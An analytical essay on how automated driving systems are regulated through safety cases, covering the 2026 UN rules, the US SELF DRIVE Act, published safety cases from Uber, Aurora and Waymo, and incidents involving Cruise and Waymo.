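The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted both UN texts on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Both require the manufacturer to support its safety claims with arguments and evidence, and to have a safety management system, meaning the company's responsibilities and procedures for managing safety throughout the life of the ADS. UN News (2026) reports that these systems must undergo audits and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility standards. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its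 vehicles and report on their safety. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The UN rules do give a standard of risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises the January 2026 draft, which requires an ADS to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes incompetent or careless. But the standard isn't numerical, so officials could disagree about whether such a driver would have noticed a badly marked closure. The UN group has drafted guidance on interpretation, which adds no obligations.

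Regulation No. 185 works through type approval. A national authority examines the vehicle's design and the manufacturer's evidence before sale, and can refuse approval. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval, which spares the manufacturer separate examinations but could also let a lenient authority admit vehicles with weak safety cases to several markets. The regulation is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), and because the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July 2026, that period cannot end before late January 2027.

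GTR No. 26 has no system of approvals. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article from the law firm Sidley, explains that each country has to write it into its own law. The United States voted for it, but American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) notes that federal safety standards must be "stated in objective terms". An inspector can measure a stopping distance objectively but has to use judgement to decide whether an argument is convincing, so NHTSA could not easily turn the GTR's requirement for a valid safety case into a federal standard.

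### The American proposals

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Robert Latta introduced as H.R. 7390 on 5 February 2026, would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system (ADS) without first developing a safety case for it. NHTSA would have until the end of September 2027 to issue a rule requiring a safety case for each version. The case would describe the operational design domain (ODD), the hazard analyses and the acceptance criteria, and explain how the vehicle handles things like school buses and emergency vehicles. Manufacturers would have to give the case to NHTSA on request.

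A replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), lists a safety management system and monitoring with SPIs among the optional contents of a safety case. The UN rules require the management system, and UL 4600 relies on SPIs to reveal false claims. A company could therefore meet the federal requirement with a case that explains why its cars avoid work zones but includes no measurement that would show if they don't.

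Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, objected to the draft before its introduction. In his testimony, Brooks (2026) said the draft would let companies put vehicles into commercial service without telling the public and before federal officials had made even a basic check of their safety. Smart Cities Dive reports that he complained that manufacturers would not have to submit safety cases routinely. He also argued that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does.

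Access on request has some merit, because developers update their software often and NHTSA might struggle to read a full safety case for every version. It could instead ask for one when crashes suggest a problem. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged ADS crashes between June and the end of 2025. Its follow-up on crash reports, including those about driver assistance, contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. But a regulator that waits for crashes cannot use the safety case to prevent the first ones. Brooks's objection is strongest where the bill limits the states. As introduced, the bill would stop a state from banning the sale of an ADS once the manufacturer had developed a safety case, even if no official had read it.

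The bill has not become law. A House subcommittee took it up on 10 February, according to The Trucker, but the House transportation committee left it out of the BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill that the committee passed in May. The act has a parallel provision for driverless trucks, which Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes as a manufacturer-led safety case requirement in place of a government safety standard. It would also let the federal truck regulator override stricter state laws.

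The full House had not voted on the transport bill by early November, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress. Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027. The truck provision has a better chance of returning. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the transportation committee, has said he will not start from scratch.

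An earlier NHTSA proposal came closer to UL 4600. AV STEP, a voluntary programme open for comment until March 2025, would have required an independent assessment of each participant's safety case, according to PolicyRisk's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. NHTSA's current plans put more weight on tests. In March 2026 it began work on performance requirements for ADS, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets them. Such a test could check whether a car stops for a standard row of cones, but it would reveal less about unusual closures, where a safety case has to explain why the car would respond safely.

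In July 2026 NHTSA also began to rewrite its 2017 guidance for developers. It plans to release draft chapters one at a time and take comments for a year, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The topics announced so far include safety management systems, remote assistance and interactions with emergency crews. The guidance will not be binding, but Sidley expects it to indicate what NHTSA regards as an unreasonable risk, which could influence the agency's investigations and enforcement (*NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

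## The safety cases companies have published and how they were received

Self-driving companies use the term "safety case" for three kinds of publication. A framework lists the claims a company intends to prove. A method description explains how the company tests those claims and decides whether the results are good enough. A full case also includes the results, so readers can check whether they support each claim. Uber, Aurora and Waymo have published frameworks or methods, but none has released a full case.

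### Uber and the Tempe crash

In March 2018 a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was meant to take over if the software failed, was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board also faulted Uber for weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its safety drivers.

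Uber stopped its self-driving programme for nine months. Quartz reported that in July 2019 the company announced the industry's first "safety case" and invited other companies to join. Uber released a framework that divided the claim of acceptable safety into smaller claims but left out the evidence. Such a list has some value, because a company that has to prove its safety drivers stay attentive must check how they behave, for instance on video from inside the car. But Uber could have written that claim in 2017 without checking it.

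Safety engineers disagreed about Uber's framework in a mailing-list thread, *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*. BJ Martin (2019) praised Uber for being open and structured without a regulator requiring it, when its rivals had produced only "marketing material about safety values". Martyn (2019) asked why Uber had not started from the processes of Airbus, Siemens and Boeing and adapted them to machine learning and cyclists. He expected companies that ignored this work to repeat decades of failures.

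### Aurora's closed case

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, took over Uber's ATG in early 2021. Its framework uses the same five headings as Uber's: the vehicle should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora picks the claims from this framework that apply to each use. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that a case for trucks with a safety driver includes claims about hiring and training drivers. A case for driverless trucks omits those claims and adds others.

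Aurora closes a claim once the related requirement has passed its tests. If a requirement fails, the company's Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, can have the risk removed or reduced, or accept it. A closed case may therefore contain known risks that the board has accepted. Aurora says it will have established an acceptable level of performance by the time it makes the launch decision, but does not give the level.

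Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after completing its safety case for that route. It gave the case to two federal agencies and several Texas ones, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*, and gave the public a safety report instead. The report covers the truck's sensors, backup systems, cybersecurity and operating conditions in some detail, but outsiders can't use it to check Aurora's claims against the test results.

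Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer behind the wheel because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but said its safety case showed that the observer was unnecessary. Outsiders did not have the case, so they could not judge whether Aurora had dealt properly with the prototype parts.

### Waymo's method

Waymo has explained its reasoning at greater length. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb et al., 2020) described the company's tests shortly before it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) then set out how Waymo would turn those tests into a formal safety case. Waymo's formal case therefore came after its launch, whereas Aurora closed its case before launching.

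The top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. It covers the whole ride-hailing service, including dispatchers, roadside crews and the remote assistants who advise a confused car. The claim could therefore fail even if the software drove perfectly. Waymo divides the hazards into three classes:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by where the sensors sit.
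- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into the car.

These hazard classes don't correspond to the standards. A badly placed sensor is an architectural hazard, but if it works as designed, the problem falls under SOTIF, not ISO 26262. The classes can also overlap, though that matters less than missing a hazard.

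Waymo needs acceptance criteria for each class of hazard. It sorts the criteria for behavioural hazards along five dimensions: the severity of the potential harm; whether the Waymo car started the conflict or responded to someone else's surprising move; which skill the criterion tests (obeying the law, staying out of conflicts or avoiding a collision); whether the system is fully working or degraded; and whether the criterion judges single events or overall rates. Plotting every criterion this way shows where the safety case has gaps.

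In Waymo's collision avoidance test, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users start, and compare the car with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. Suppose that in 100 simulated cut-ins the car avoids eight collisions that the model driver would have had, but has three that the model driver would have avoided. The car has five fewer collisions overall, which may be enough to pass. The test doesn't cover conflicts that the Waymo car starts, or driving with a broken sensor, so other criteria have to cover those. Someone also has to examine the three collisions one by one, since a good total can hide dangerous behavior. For this reason, Favarò and colleagues want criteria for both single events and overall rates.

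### Testing the case itself

Waymo also has a test for whether its safety case is credible. For each criterion, Waymo must argue that the criterion is reasonable and present credible evidence that the car meets it. In the cut-in example, it would have to explain why an attentive driver is the right comparison, and show that the simulator is accurate and that the 100 cut-ins represent what happens on the road. It must also assess whether the criteria together are enough to support the top claim, and whether staff follow the procedures described.

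Favarò and colleagues address Leveson's objection about confirmation bias. Waymo's template has a column for the limits of each argument and another for alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Different people write the case and run the tests, and someone else reviews it for bias. These are sensible precautions, but the writers and reviewers all work for Waymo. Waymo also built the case around tests it already used. This keeps the case close to what engineers do, but makes it easier to overlook a hazard that none of those tests was designed to find.

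The paper calls itself "a methods paper, not a results paper" and acknowledges that a well-made argument does not mean the vehicle is good. The template's evidence column links to internal files that readers outside Waymo cannot open.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve new software, a new vehicle or a new area. Six concern driving: collision avoidance, predicted collision rates, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, situations that could cause severe injuries, and improper stops that hold up traffic. Four concern the company's processes, from hazard analysis to monitoring cars in service. The last two cover cyberattacks and software bugs.

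The person in charge of each method reports on the new release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog, starting with part of the fleet or capping the miles driven in one city. A cap on mileage limits how many people the cars could hurt if the prediction is wrong, but it doesn't change the risk to a passenger on any one trip.

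Waymo's board weighs all twelve criteria together, so failing one does not automatically block a release, although Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has done so before. Koopman, UL 4600's lead author, uses a stricter definition of safety. In a 2024 talk, he called a system acceptable if a safety case shows that it "meets all safety constraints" (Koopman, 2024). If staying out of closed work zones is one of those constraints, a low crash rate cannot make up for breaking it, whereas Waymo's board could in principle decide that it does. Waymo's approach is easier to apply, because no vehicle meets every requirement perfectly, but it gives more discretion to a board that wants to launch.

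Waymo sets its targets before each review but did not publish them in the paper. One criterion has ">X% per grouping" where a figure would go. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum scores. Such agreement is lacking, and *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no generally effective way to decide when an automated driving system is safe enough. But Waymo could publish its internal targets without waiting for that agreement. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a release passed easily, barely passed, or passed because the board had lowered the target.

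### What the auditors checked

Aurora and Waymo both hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm. In 2024 it spent two months examining Aurora's safety management system, and interviewed the chief executive and randomly chosen employees. According to Waymo (2025), it audited the company's processes for managing the safety case and the remote assistance programme. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and visited the remote assistance operation for several days. They concluded that both Waymo programmes followed industry best practice.

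These audits are useful evidence that the companies follow their own procedures but, as the companies describe them, did not establish that the vehicles are safe enough. An auditor can confirm that Waymo has a proper process for setting a target for collisions with cyclists without judging whether the target allows too many. The main criteria came from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group in which Aurora says it takes an active role. When TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme for emergency crews, a Waymo manager said the company had "spent years informing industry best practices" (Waymo, 2024). Companies with experience should help write best practices, but auditing a company against practices it helped write is less independent than it sounds.

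### The dispute over disclosure

Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* says that a safety case includes "the actual results of validation tests". Waymo has not published a safety case by that definition. In October 2025 a member of a safety engineers' mailing list asked whether Waymo had a public, externally verified case. Ladkin replied in *Waymo cars coming to London* (2025) that he did not know, but assumed there were separate cases for California and Arizona.

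Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* that no self-driving company had previously shared as much about its safety processes. It has also published research papers on its collision tests and crash record, which other researchers can criticise. But it has not published how those results relate to the targets that the Safety Board applied.

In January 2022 Waymo sued the California Department of Motor Vehicles to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application, including details of how its cars handle emergencies. Waymo said these were trade secrets that would help competitors, and a judge sided with it the next month. The argument is reasonable for sensor designs or software but weaker for acceptance criteria, since a rival would learn little about Waymo's technology from the number of collisions its board tolerates.

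In October 2023, Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's transport authority that regulators should require companies to report injuries, crashes, traffic violations and disruptions to emergency services. These events happen on public roads, and reporting them reveals nothing about how the software works. The reports cannot replace a safety case, because they describe events that have already happened, but they would let outsiders check some of its predictions.

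### Cruise

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, showed regulators why they could not rely on the information a company volunteers. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

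*Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2024) summed up the public message of several companies, including Cruise before the crash, as "Safety is our #1 priority". That slogan is too vague for a crash to disprove, but the Cruise crash could have disproved a specific claim such as "after a collision, the car does not move until someone has checked that nobody is underneath".

Cruise commissioned two inquiries, which reported in January 2024. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so started to pull over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees knew about the dragging before they met regulators but did not point it out. They relied on a video to show it, and a poor internet connection interrupted the playback in some meetings. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators,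 but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal settlement that it had given federal investigators a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

The Cruise crash bears on claims about what a car does after a collision and whether the company reports problems honestly. Aurora's 2025 report addresses the first. After a collision, once Aurora's truck has stopped completely, the system prevents it from moving again. This would keep the truck from dragging someone as the Cruise car did, but it could also leave the truck standing in a fast lane, so Aurora has to argue in its safety case that staying put is the smaller risk.

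### Waymo's record on the road

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis, the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes over that distance than comparable human drivers. This strongly supports the claim that the service causes fewer injuries than human driving. Waymo uses such figures to check its earlier predictions, while its safety case covers the decision to launch.

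The figure doesn't settle every claim in that case. As in road testing, a low injury rate does not establish a low death rate. In August 2025 Waymo's published comparison covered only surface streets, so it provided little evidence about freeway safety. The total also includes miles driven with older software, and Koopman warned in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* against assuming that updates never introduce new defects. Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week when he wrote that. It now gives more than half a million, so a bad update could affect many more people before anyone noticed.

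Koopman also argues that lower overall risk is not enough. He wants companies to avoid driving negligently or shifting risk unfairly onto particular groups. A robotaxi fleet could injure fewer people in total and still put road workers in more danger than human drivers do.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving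 cars* (2026).

Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They therefore added nothing to the injury count, and the 82% figure would be the same however many closures the cars entered without hitting anyone. The incidents are relevant to the claims that the cars follow traffic rules and that Waymo has found and controlled the situations most likely to cause severe injuries.

The November incidents also bear on the claim that Waymo corrects problems it finds on the road. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June, and the DMV says that restrictions and corrective measures were in place before the November incidents. The monitoring worked in that the hazard was known, but the remedy was inadequate. This is more serious for a safety case than a first incident,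 because the argument for continuing to drive depended on the remedy.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and a police officer had to get in and move it. The incident came about four months after Waymo announced that its remote assistance programme had passed the audit. The audit's finding that remote staff followed best practice could still be correct, but Waymo also needs evidence that they can clear a road quickly when an ambulance is waiting, or that emergency crews can do it themselves.

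The freeway restriction will stay until Waymo convinces the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Driving correctly through a reconstruction of the Route 101 closure would be weak evidence, since engineers could tune the software to that layout. The DMV would learn more from tests on closures the engineers had not seen when they designed the fix.
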